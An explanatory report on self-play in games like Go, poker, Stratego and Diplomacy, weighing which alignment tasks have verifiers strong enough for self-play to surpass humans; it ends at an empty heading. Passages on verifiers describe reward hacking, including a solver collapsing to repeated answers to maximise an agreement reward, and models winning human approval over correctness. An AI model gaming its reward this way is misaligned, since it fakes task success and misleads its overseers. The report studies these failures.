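# Which alignment tasks have verifiers strong enough for self-play to exceed humans

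## What do self-play and verification mean, and which alignment tasks are in question?

Self-play trains an AI system on experience that the system generates itself, by playing against copies of itself or setting tasks for them. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on the method, recounts that Gerald Tesauro used self-play in the 1990s to train the backgammon program TD-Gammon. Later teams applied it to the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. In Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), it has produced programs stronger than any person. Over the past few years, researchers have also tried it on language models, with mixed results.

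Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Today it relies heavily on people rating what models produce. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, point out that once a model is about as good as its supervisors, their feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it. Self-play seems to offer a way around this limit, because a program can find the best move in Go without anyone already knowing it. But self-play needs a way to decide who won, and while the rules of Go provide one, it is far less clear what would do so for much of alignment.

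### One game of Go

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone. Training starts with a neural network with random parameters. For any board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a number, v, that estimates how the game will end.

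The same network plays both Black and White. Before each move, the program searches many possible continuations, spending most of them on moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. The search produces new move probabilities, which are normally better than the network's first guess because the search has looked ahead. The program picks a move from those probabilities, then repeats the process for the other side.

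When the game is over, the program scores the final position by the rules: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network so that the estimate v moves closer to the actual result, z, and the network's move probabilities, p, move closer to the search's probabilities, π. Training minimises (z − v)² − πᵀ log p, plus a penalty on large parameters. The slightly better network then plays itself again. Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 such updates, each on a batch of 4,096 positions.

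AlphaZero uses the result of each game to train its position estimate, which guides the search, and the search trains its choice of moves. A good move can therefore become more probable even if the player who made it loses. The common summary of self-play, "the winner's moves get reinforced", fits simpler programs well enough but not AlphaZero.

The opponent improves as fast as the player, so the games never become too easy. The final score is a ground-truth outcome signal, meaning that the task itself determines the result, regardless of anyone's opinion of the play.

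In Go, the rules are the verifier, which is whatever decides during training whether to accept an output. A verifier can also be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, another model or a person. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word more narrowly, for checks that are guaranteed to be sound, and calls the rest judges. The broad sense is more useful for comparing tasks, since a proof checker and a human rater do the same job in training and differ mainly in how often they are wrong.

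### Methods that resemble self-play

Much of the evidence about self-play and alignment comes from related methods, and it is easy to mistake their results for those of self-play.

Imitation, the oldest method, trains a program on records of what people did. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, dropped this step and used no expert data beyond the rules of the game (*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A program trained by imitation can still outperform the people it learned from. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) cites work from 1970 in which a simple model, fitted to experts' own predictions, did better on new cases than the experts. This was probably because the model applied the experts' rule more consistently than they did, and gains of that kind end once the inconsistency is gone.

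Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a standard way to train language models on mathematics and code. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check returns 1 or 0, and training makes accepted attempts more likely. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective as maximising expected reward over a fixed distribution of tasks. The model generates its own attempts, but people wrote the problems, which do not get harder as the model improves. Writing problems is also slow. The paper cites the benchmark AppWorld, whose makers reported five months of human effort on generating the data. The reward in RLVR is less noisy than one learned from human ratings, but correct answers may be rare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that RLVR applies only where someone can check outputs objectively.

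Another method is search guided by a score. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of computer programs, has a language model propose changes to them, and scores each result with a fixed evaluator. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the score might be the number of edges in a graph or the density of a packing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to a safety problem, designing probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), and recommends it for problems that reduce to optimising one or a few numbers.

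Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) belongs here too. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed and ran alignment experiments, and a remote server scored each idea. This was not self-play, because the copies pooled their findings instead of competing, and the score guided their next experiment without retraining them.

The verifier has the same role in RLVR, scored search and self-play, so a finding about verifiers in one applies reasonably well to the others. But only results from self-play can show whether a model can keep inventing useful problems for itself.

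### Proposers and solvers

Most tasks for language models have no opponent, so asymmetric self-play gives copies of the model different roles. A proposer sets problems and a solver attempts them. The idea came from work on navigation and robot control. In the version *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes, the proposer earns a reward when the solver fails, and the solver earns one when it succeeds.

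Taken literally, that rule rewards the proposer for impossible problems. Many later systems therefore reward intermediate difficulty. Liu and colleagues set the reward to 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The reward is 1 for a problem the solver gets right half the time, 0.2 for one it gets right 90% of the time, and 0 for one it always or never solves.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop of this kind on a small coding task. The proposer writes a Python function and an input. An interpreter runs the function and records the true output. A filter then checks whether the problem is fit to train on, for instance by running the function twice to see if the output matches. The solver predicts the output sixteen times per problem, and training updates both the proposer and the solver.

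When a proposer writes the problems for self-play, verification has to cover the problems as well as the answers, because a proposer can write a problem that is broken, ambiguous or pointless. Go doesn't need this extra check, since its rules already define a sound contest.

### How a verifier can mislead training

Where no rule or test exists, developers often use a model judge, a language model whose verdict serves as the training reward. The judge may be a separate model or the model being trained. *SPADE* lists examples of self-judging, along with a substitute that takes less compute and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the strongest signal, followed by tests and other execution feedback, learned judges, and a model's own confidence. They observe that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order, though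 they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the verifier's errors instead of doing the task better. For example, code can pass every available test and still fail on untested inputs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, start from the fact that the reward counts every accepted output, whether or not it is correct. Suppose that early in training 50% of a model's outputs are correct and another 10% are wrong but accepted, and that later 40% are correct and 45% are wrong but accepted. The reward has risen from 0.60 to 0.85 while the model has become worse at the task. The damage depends on the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and on whether the model can learn to repeat the accepted errors.

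A plateau is the point at which further training stops helping. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trace a plateau in their theorem-proving system to the proposer. A proof checker vets every proof, so false proofs did not cause it. When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the proposer increasingly produced long, convoluted statements that were hard to prove, and the solver learned little from them.

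A collapse is worse because training makes true performance fall. Pu and colleagues produced one by rewarding the solver for agreeing with its own other attempts and removing the filter on problems. Within about 200 steps, the agreement reward was close to its maximum. Accuracy fell from about 14% to below 1%. The solver had learned to give the same answer every time, which earned the full reward.

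### How much of the gap a weak supervisor can close

One measure recurs in alignment experiments, the performance gap recovered (PGR). It comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who wanted to study in advance what happens when people supervise systems more capable than themselves. They let a weak model stand in for the people. First they train the weak model on true answers. Next they train a strong model using only the weak model's labels. Finally they train another copy of the strong model on true answers, to see how well it could have done. Then:

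PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the strong model trained on true answers scores 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak model, and 1 means it did as well as it does when trained on true answers. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised GPT-4.

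Calculating performance gap recovered (PGR) requires the strong ceiling, which is the strong model's performance when trained on true answers. Nobody can calculate it for a task on which people are the weak supervisors and no better source of labels exists. PGR therefore measures methods on test problems with known answers, and a perfect score on those is not by itself evidence of superhuman performance.

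### What counts as exceeding humans

A system is superhuman at a task if it outperforms the best available human experts on the task's own outcome measure. In Go, this is easy to check by having the system play champions and counting its wins.

When people also supply the verdicts, and the "right" label for a sentence is whatever most annotators chose, a model is marked wrong every time it disagrees with them, even when it is right. Xu and colleagues therefore separate agreement with annotators from accuracy against a true answer that nobody observes, and they show that agreement can sometimes put bounds on accuracy. Suppose a large group of people label the same items, and any two of them agree 81% of the time. If one person being right makes it no less likely that another is right, their average accuracy cannot be much above the square root of 0.81, or 90%. A model that matches the majority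 label 93% of the time has a true accuracy of at least 93%, provided that wherever the majority is wrong, the model gives the true answer more often than any particular wrong one. That would make it more accurate than the average annotator.

The proviso is doubtful for a model that learned from the same crowd's labels, because it may also have learned the crowd's shared mistakes. Outperforming the average annotator is also much easier than outperforming the best expert. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) finds claims of superhuman language understanding poorly grounded, and recommends that researchers report how many annotators they used, how they trained them and how they computed the human score.

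The problem is harder in alignment. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that human judgment is systematically flawed on some research tasks, so approval does not show correctness. Self-play against human verdicts on such a task could produce a superhuman system, but its superhuman skill might be winning approval rather than doing the task well. Telling the difference requires an answer that does not depend on the people who give the verdicts.

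### Ten alignment tasks

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where anyone can verify success, to "fuzzy" ones, such as deciding what a research paper implies, where reasonable experts may disagree. They think alignment has unusually many fuzzy tasks, because researchers ultimately want to know whether a deployed model will misbehave, and they cannot safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. Still, the ten alignment tasks below differ a great deal in what could serve as a verifier.

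- Proving specified properties of a system: a person or a model states in formal language what a program must do, and a formal verifier accepts or rejects the proof that it does so, as in the self-play system of *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025).
- Finding flaws in another model's work: given some code, a proof or a report, the model has to point to an error that is really there.
- Predicting how a model will behave: the forecast comes first, and then someone runs the model on the input in question.
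- Attack and defence against a written policy: one model looks for prompts that make another break a stated rule, while the other has to keep the rule without refusing harmless requests.
- Reducing a measured alignment failure: the aim is a better score on benchmarks for a fault such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which Anthropic has had Claude attempt for ten kinds of failure.
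- Detecting hidden goals or knowledge that nobody planted: an auditor has to work out whether a model has an undisclosed aim, or knows something it does not report, when no experimenter built the answer in.
- Judging arguments on questions with no known answer: a judge hears the case for each side and has to pick the one that is right, with nothing to look up afterwards.
- Forecasting an action's consequences: the model says what will follow if a person, a company or an AI system takes a given step.
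- Predicting people's considered judgments: the target is what people would conclude after learning the facts and thinking them over, which may differ from what they say when first asked.
- Deciding which values are right: here the question is what people ought to value, and even unanimous agreement might not settle it.

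## Where has self-play beaten the best human players?

Programs that learned by self-play have beaten the best available human players at two-player poker, the board game Stratego and the online strategy game Generals.io. One beat the world champions at a restricted version of Dota 2, and another beat a group of strong professionals at six-player poker. The evidence in Go, chess and shogi is strong but less direct, because the programs that used no human games beat other programs that had already beaten top players. TD-Gammon in backgammon and AlphaStar in StarCraft II came close to the best human players without clearly surpassing them.

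### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with essentially the same loop that AlphaZero later used. A network proposes moves, a search improves on them, and the network learns from the search's moves and the final result of the game. Most of the improvement between rounds comes from the search.

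The program runs 1,600 simulations per move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of play through a growing tree of continuations. At every step it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions already reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.

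The bonus makes the search try different moves. A move with P = 0.40 and three visits has a bonus proportional to 0.10, while an untried move with P = 0.12 has a larger bonus, proportional to 0.12. The search therefore starts with the moves with the highest P and turns to others if those lead to poor positions. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages for every move along the path.

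After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts, N, into new move probabilities, π, which are proportional to N^(1/τ). τ controls how heavily π weights the most visited move. With τ = 1, if only two moves were visited, 1,200 and 400 times, their probabilities are 75% and 25%. Training moves the network's P towards π, so the next search starts from better probabilities.

The search gives the network a correction for every move, which is much more detailed than a single win or loss at the end. But the search relies on the network's own estimates of who is ahead. If the network learned only from those estimates, their errors could reinforce each other from one round to the next. The final score, which comes from outside the network, corrects those errors.

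Search also accounts for much of the program's strength during play. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search.

To see what human games would have added, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program beat it within 24 hours of training. The self-play program rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then replaced some of them with new ones. It learned "ladders", a capturing pattern that people learn early, only late in training.

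AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues note that chess programs were already superhuman, but people had tuned them heavily for chess. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero still played better than Stockfish, and it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go.

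Twenty-five years earlier, self-play needed more help from people. In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro reports that the program reached a strong intermediate level from a raw description of the board. It came "extremely close" to the world's best players only after he added hand-crafted features to its input. According to the catalogue *Backgammon Books*, the program trained on 300,000 games against itself and played a 31-game match in 1991 against Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

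### Why two-player zero-sum games are special

All the games so far are two-player and zero-sum, which means that whatever one side wins, the other loses. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that finite games of this kind have a value that each side can secure. Let x be the first player's probabilities over its strategies, y the second player's, and A the table of payoffs to the first player. Then:

max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy = v

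The left side is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. The right side is the lowest average payoff the second player can hold the first player to. By the theorem, the two are equal. A pair of strategies that achieves this value is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

If the rules favour neither side, the game's value v is 0. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain that a player who uses an equilibrium strategy will then not lose on average, no matter what the opponent does. This minimax guarantee matters a great deal for self-play because the program has never played a human before its first match.

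Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against Rock, a player who throws each option a third of the time scores 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 0 on average. The average is also 0 against Paper, Scissors or any mixture of the three.

If a player throws Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always throws Paper earns an average of 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0.25 per game. This is the strategy's exploitability, or how much more it loses to a worst-case opponent than an equilibrium strategy would.

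In this game the balanced player never wins on average either. In poker, however, people make mistakes that lose them money against a program playing an equilibrium strategy, even though the program doesn't look for their weaknesses.

The guarantee weakens with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many of them, so if each player computes a different one, their combined choices probably won't be an equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium strategies that the players compute separately always form an equilibrium when combined.

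Zero-sum scoring also rules out one kind of reward hacking. Two copies of a model cannot both gain from a shared trick if their rewards add up to zero. Pu, Weng and colleagues did not have this safeguard when they rewarded a language model for agreeing with itself, because no opponent lost reward when the model gained it.

### Why self-play can go in circles

The minimax guarantee applies to the equilibrium strategy, which naive self-play may never reach. Suppose each version of a rock-paper-scissors program learns only the best reply to the version before it. If the first plays Rock, the second plays Paper, the third Scissors and the fourth Rock again. Each later version beats its predecessor in every game, yet the fourth is no better than the first. Wins against the previous version are therefore weak evidence of progress.

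Fictitious self-play avoids this by training each version against an even mixture of all earlier ones. If the first version plays Rock, the best reply is Paper. Against half Rock and half Paper, Paper earns 0.5, Scissors 0 and Rock −0.5, so the program plays Paper again. Scissors becomes the best reply only when Paper makes up more than two-thirds of the history. The program still cycles through the three moves, but it repeats each one for longer and longer, and the overall proportions approach a third each. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy across all versions converges to a Nash equilibrium.

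Poker programs compute an average strategy by a different method, counterfactual regret minimisation. After a simulated hand, the program calculates how much more or less each alternative action would have earned than the one it took, and adds the difference to a running total called the action's "regret". In rock-paper-scissors, playing Rock against Paper scores −1. Scissors would have scored 1, so its regret is 2, and Paper would have scored 0, so its regret is 1. A common rule is to choose actions in proportion to their regret, so the program would next play Scissors two-thirds of the time and Paper one-third. The current strategy may keep changing, but in two-player zero-sum games the average strategy over all rounds converges to an equilibrium.

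Brown and Sandholm (2017) used this method for Libratus, which played heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. The full game has about 10^161 decision points, so they ran self-play on a simplified version and had Libratus work out a finer strategy during each hand. The simplified strategy alone did no better than the previous best program. With the finer calculations, Libratus beat that program by 63 thousandths of a big blind per hand, give or take 28. (The big blind is a forced bet that a player makes at the start of a hand.)

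During its match against four professionals, Libratus spent the nights using more self-play to refine the parts of its strategy that were too coarse. It chose those parts based on the bet sizes the professionals had used most. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that Libratus finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead over 120,000 hands.

Pluribus, from the same researchers, used a similar method for six-player poker, where no such convergence proof holds. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed only to beat elite professionals. Pluribus won by an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. That is a high win rate, but the evidence is weaker than for Libratus, which won by 147 thousandths per hand over twelve times as many hands. Self-play can evidently produce very strong play even where theory doesn't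 guarantee it.

A large neural network cannot easily store the average of millions of past strategies, so other teams kept past versions of their networks as opponents. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI Five against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the other 20%.

AlphaStar used a more elaborate population, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues call a "league" in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It was built around three main agents, one for each of the game's races. The main agents played themselves and past members of the league, with more games against the opponents that beat them most often. "Main exploiters" trained only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, and "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the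 whole population.

In a simplified version of the setup, naive self-play reached almost the same Elo rating as the mixed training that the main agents used (1,519 against 1,540). But it forgot more about how to beat its past versions. Its win rate against the hardest of them averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for fictitious self-play. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Most of the forgetting would not have been visible from a single rating, because a player can be strong on average and still lose to a strategy it used to beat.

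### When winning is too rare to learn from

In StarCraft II and Dota 2, the winner is as clear as in Go, but an untrained agent's random actions almost never lead to anything worth learning from. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. To discover that air units are better, it would have to carry out a precise sequence of instructions over thousands of steps, and clumsy attempts would make it lose more often.

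AlphaStar's training combined self-play with human games. AlphaStar first learned to predict the actions in a public set of human replays, which alone put it above 84% of human players. During self-play, a penalty kept it from drifting too far from human play, and it sometimes earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. After 44 days of league training, it ranked above 99.8% of players.

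In a simplified setup, AlphaStar's agent scored 1,540 with all these uses of human data, 936 when it only imitated people, and 149 with no human data. Human games gave the agent a starting point and a range of strategies to explore, and training on wins and losses raised it well above the average of the players it had copied. AlphaStar played anonymous opponents on the public server, so its ranking does not show that it beat the best player.

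A detailed reward gave OpenAI Five a head start. Winning earned 5 points, and many smaller events also added or subtracted points. For instance, destroying an enemy barracks added 6 and a hero's death subtracted 1. Members of the OpenAI team chose the amounts at the start of the project, using their knowledge of the game. To keep the game zero-sum, they subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each player's. They made only minor use of human game records, to randomise which items the heroes bought during training.

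Rewarding gold and kills is risky, because a program could learn to collect them without winning. Berner and colleagues also trained a program in a small run without the extra rewards. It learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently but needed far more experience. So the extra rewards mainly sped up learning, at least up to that modest level of skill.

OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0, although the match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Of the 3,193 public teams that played it the following week, 29 won at least once. Brown and Sandholm observe that people learned to beat both the Dota 2 and StarCraft systems with experience, possibly because neither training method was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

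### Results from 2025 and 2026

Self-play took longer to reach expert level in Stratego than in any other classical board game that well-funded teams attempted. Each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, which allows more than 10^33 possible configurations. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, which learned from scratch and reached human-expert level without any search. DeepNash was still weaker than the best human players, but DeepMind (2022) reported that it reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform.

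*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego. In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history, Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars.

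Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos with a pull towards random play, strong at first and weaker later, instead of using a league or an average of past strategies. They also made large updates early and small ones late. In rock-paper-scissors, a pull of this kind stops the program from jumping all the way from Rock to Paper, so its strategy circles closer and closer to an even mix of the three moves. When they weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast but then became predictable, which made it easy to exploit and less able to learn.

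Ataraxos also had to guess its opponent's hidden pieces. Self-play made this easy to teach because the simulator tracks where every piece is, so each game provided exact answers for training a second network to make the guesses. Ataraxos could then use the guesses to search ahead during play, which DeepNash did not do.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used even fewer training aids to build an agent for Generals.io, which, like StarCraft II, is a real-time game with hidden information. The agent learned from wins and losses alone, without human data, a league or extra rewards, in seven days on four graphics processors. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players. Charles University's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* reports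 260 billion time steps of training.

These results make training in leagues and on human games look less essential than AlphaStar suggested. But Generals.io is a simpler game than StarCraft II, with rules that take about a minute to learn. The results don't show whether an agent could do without leagues and human games in StarCraft II, where it has about 10^26 possible actions at each step.

### What the strongest programs had in common

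| System and game | Outcome signal in training | Human data | Amount of self-play | Result against people | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD-Gammon, backgammon | Game result | No games; hand-crafted features in the best version | 300,000 games | Close to the world's best | Tesauro |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | Win or loss | None | 4.9 million games in 3 days; 29 million in a longer run | Beat the program that defeated Lee Sedol 100–0, and one that had beaten top professionals 60–0 by 89–11 | Silver and colleagues |
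| AlphaZero, Go, chess and shogi | Win, draw or loss | None | 700,000 training updates | Played programs, not people | Silver and colleagues |
| Libratus, two-player poker | Chips won or lost | None in initial training; opponents' bet sizes guided later additions | Simulated hands before the match, with more each night | Beat Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou | Brown and Sandholm |
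| Pluribus, six-player poker | Chips won or lost | None | 8 days on one 64-core server | Beat 13 professionals, five at a time, over 10,000 hands | Brown and Sandholm |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | Win or loss plus extra rewards | Item choices only | 180 days of training over 10 months | Beat OG 2–0 | Berner and colleagues |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | Win or loss plus rewards for following human strategies | Replays, used throughout | 44 days; almost 900 saved players | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Vinyals and colleagues |
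| Ataraxos, Stratego | Win, draw or loss | None | 163 million games | Beat Pim Niemeijer 15–1, with 4 draws | Sokota and colleagues |
| Generals.io agent | Win or loss | None | 260 billion time steps | Beat the top two players 189–67 and 32–18 | Straka and colleagues |

Most of these programs clearly didn't need human data. In all of their games, the rules determine the result exactly and with almost no computation, however strong the players become. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) cited clear-cut performance measures as a reason to study board games. Because every game has such a measure, these results don't show how well self-play would do without one. OpenAI Five comes closest to a test because people invented much of its reward, but the reward still included winning, and the final match was decided by who won.

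The record shows that an exact game result is not enough to guarantee strong play. DeepNash and Ataraxos played the same game under essentially the same rules, and neither learned from human games. DeepNash played about thirty times as many training games, at roughly 500 times the computing cost, but was the weaker player because of how the programs differed in learning and search. Similarly, AlphaStar scored only 149 without human data, even though the rules determined the winner of that agent's games as accurately as they did for the others.

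Fast simulation also matters. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to work for strategic problems that have "fast, accurate simulators", and they built one for Stratego that runs millions of moves per second. If a task's results were just as reliable but each took a week, a learner would get about fifty a year.

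## Where does self-play fall short even in games?

Self-play can fail even when the rules score every game perfectly. Programs trained with copies of themselves often cooperate badly with people, and programs that beat the best human players can still lose to weak opponents that exploit a flaw in their play.

### Why copies settle on private conventions

Suppose two people are walking towards each other in a corridor. They pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and otherwise they collide. Both receive the same payoff:

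| | Second walker keeps left | Second walker keeps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First walker keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| First walker keeps right | 0 | 1 |

If the other walker keeps left with probability q, keeping left scores q on average and keeping right scores 1 − q. An untrained program starts near q = 0.5. If by chance it starts at 0.52, left scores slightly more than right with a copy, so training makes left more likely. This raises left's average score further, until the program always keeps left. A second run that starts at 0.48 ends up always keeping right. Each program scores a perfect 1 with its own copy, but the two programs score 0 with each other.

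Both conventions are equilibria, but unlike equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games, they are worthless when one player follows one and the partner follows the other. The score is always correct, but it carries no information about which convention a future partner will use.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2020) describes a game with ten levers where two strangers are rewarded only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 when paired with its copy. But strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine on average, for an average reward of 0.11. They would do better with the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can both single out.

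Their method, other-play, finds that lever by shuffling the labels of interchangeable actions in every training game, separately for each copy of the agent. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the score of two strategies trained together, while other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all such relabellings φ. Other-play helps only with conventions that are arbitrary because of a known symmetry in the game.

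The card game Hanabi has the same problem on a larger scale. Players work together to build five stacks of cards for a shared score of up to 25. They can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints. Programs playing with copies of themselves have averaged 24.61 (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025). *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of how they do it, in which one copy hints "blue" to get the other to play the first card from the left. A person would probably think the hint was about colour. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), teams of different learning agents scored only slightly above zero.

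### Diplomacy without messages

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They submit their orders at the same time, and one player's unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to work out each other's plans from the moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play without human data. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, with an average score of 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, where an average player scores one-seventh (14.3%), one DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, and one SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs.

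DORA had evidently learned to play well, but only among players with the same habits. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained a second DORA that differed only in its random seed. When one copy of either version played six copies of the other, it scored between 3% and 8%. So the problem also arises with AI players, not just with people. The training method and scoring were much the same in the two-player and seven-player games, so the need to cooperate is the most likely reason for the difference in results.

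### How a pull towards human play works

If the problem is that self-play picks the wrong convention, one remedy is to tell it which convention people use. The same group did this in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). They first trained a network to imitate human games. Then, during self-play, each player maximised

u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

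where u(π) is the expected game score of strategy π, τ is the imitation network's strategy, and KL measures how far the probabilities in π are from those in τ. The number λ sets the strength of the pull.

If the other players' strategies are fixed, the best strategy multiplies each move's human probability by e^(Q/λ), where Q is the move's expected score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B's expected score is 0.1 higher. The program plays B 11% of the time with λ = 1, 23% with λ = 0.1, and more than 99.9% with λ = 0.01. A moderate pull towards human play therefore lets the program correct clear human mistakes. When two conventions have the same expected score, the pull favours the one people use.

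The resulting program, Diplodocus, assumed that the other players had a range of λ values, so that some stayed close to human habits and others played more for the score. After the first turn, it used a very low λ for its own moves. AlphaStar's similar penalty mainly helped it explore.

A program trained first on human games and then by ordinary self-play did worse than Diplodocus because it drifted away from human habits. In games among a mixed group of programs, it scored 15%, while two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

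Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people. Everyone was anonymous, and the people knew that one player was a program but not which. The organisers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, averaging 27% and 26%. A program trained only to play well against the imitation network came sixth, and DORA came 32nd with 13%.

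Each Diplodocus score had a standard error of four percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger.

A similar approach worked in Hanabi. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two programs that used human data scored higher than experts did when playing with a varied group of strangers. The experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours, did better when paired with other experts. This suggests that Hanabi teams, whether of people or programs, play well partly because their members share habits.

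### Practising with many kinds of partner

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no human data, which they call Fictitious Co-Play. They used a simulator based on the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random seeds and saved each one at the start, middle and end of training. Then they trained a new agent to work with all of these saved versions, which stayed fixed. The different seeds supplied different conventions, and the early versions stood in for unskilled partners.

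In a study with 114 people, teams that included this agent delivered more soups than teams with an agent trained by self-play or with one trained alongside an imitation of human players. People also preferred it as a partner. With a simulated human partner, the agent averaged 10.6 deliveries when its training had included unskilled partners as well as fully trained ones, but only 4.7 when it had included just the fully trained ones.

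Fictitious Co-Play still assumes that people want what the score rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is more efficient to make, so all the practice partners learn to make it. An agent trained with them spoils the plan of a person who prefers to make tomato soup. Strouse and colleagues also warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large number of partners.

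### Language models that improved with people

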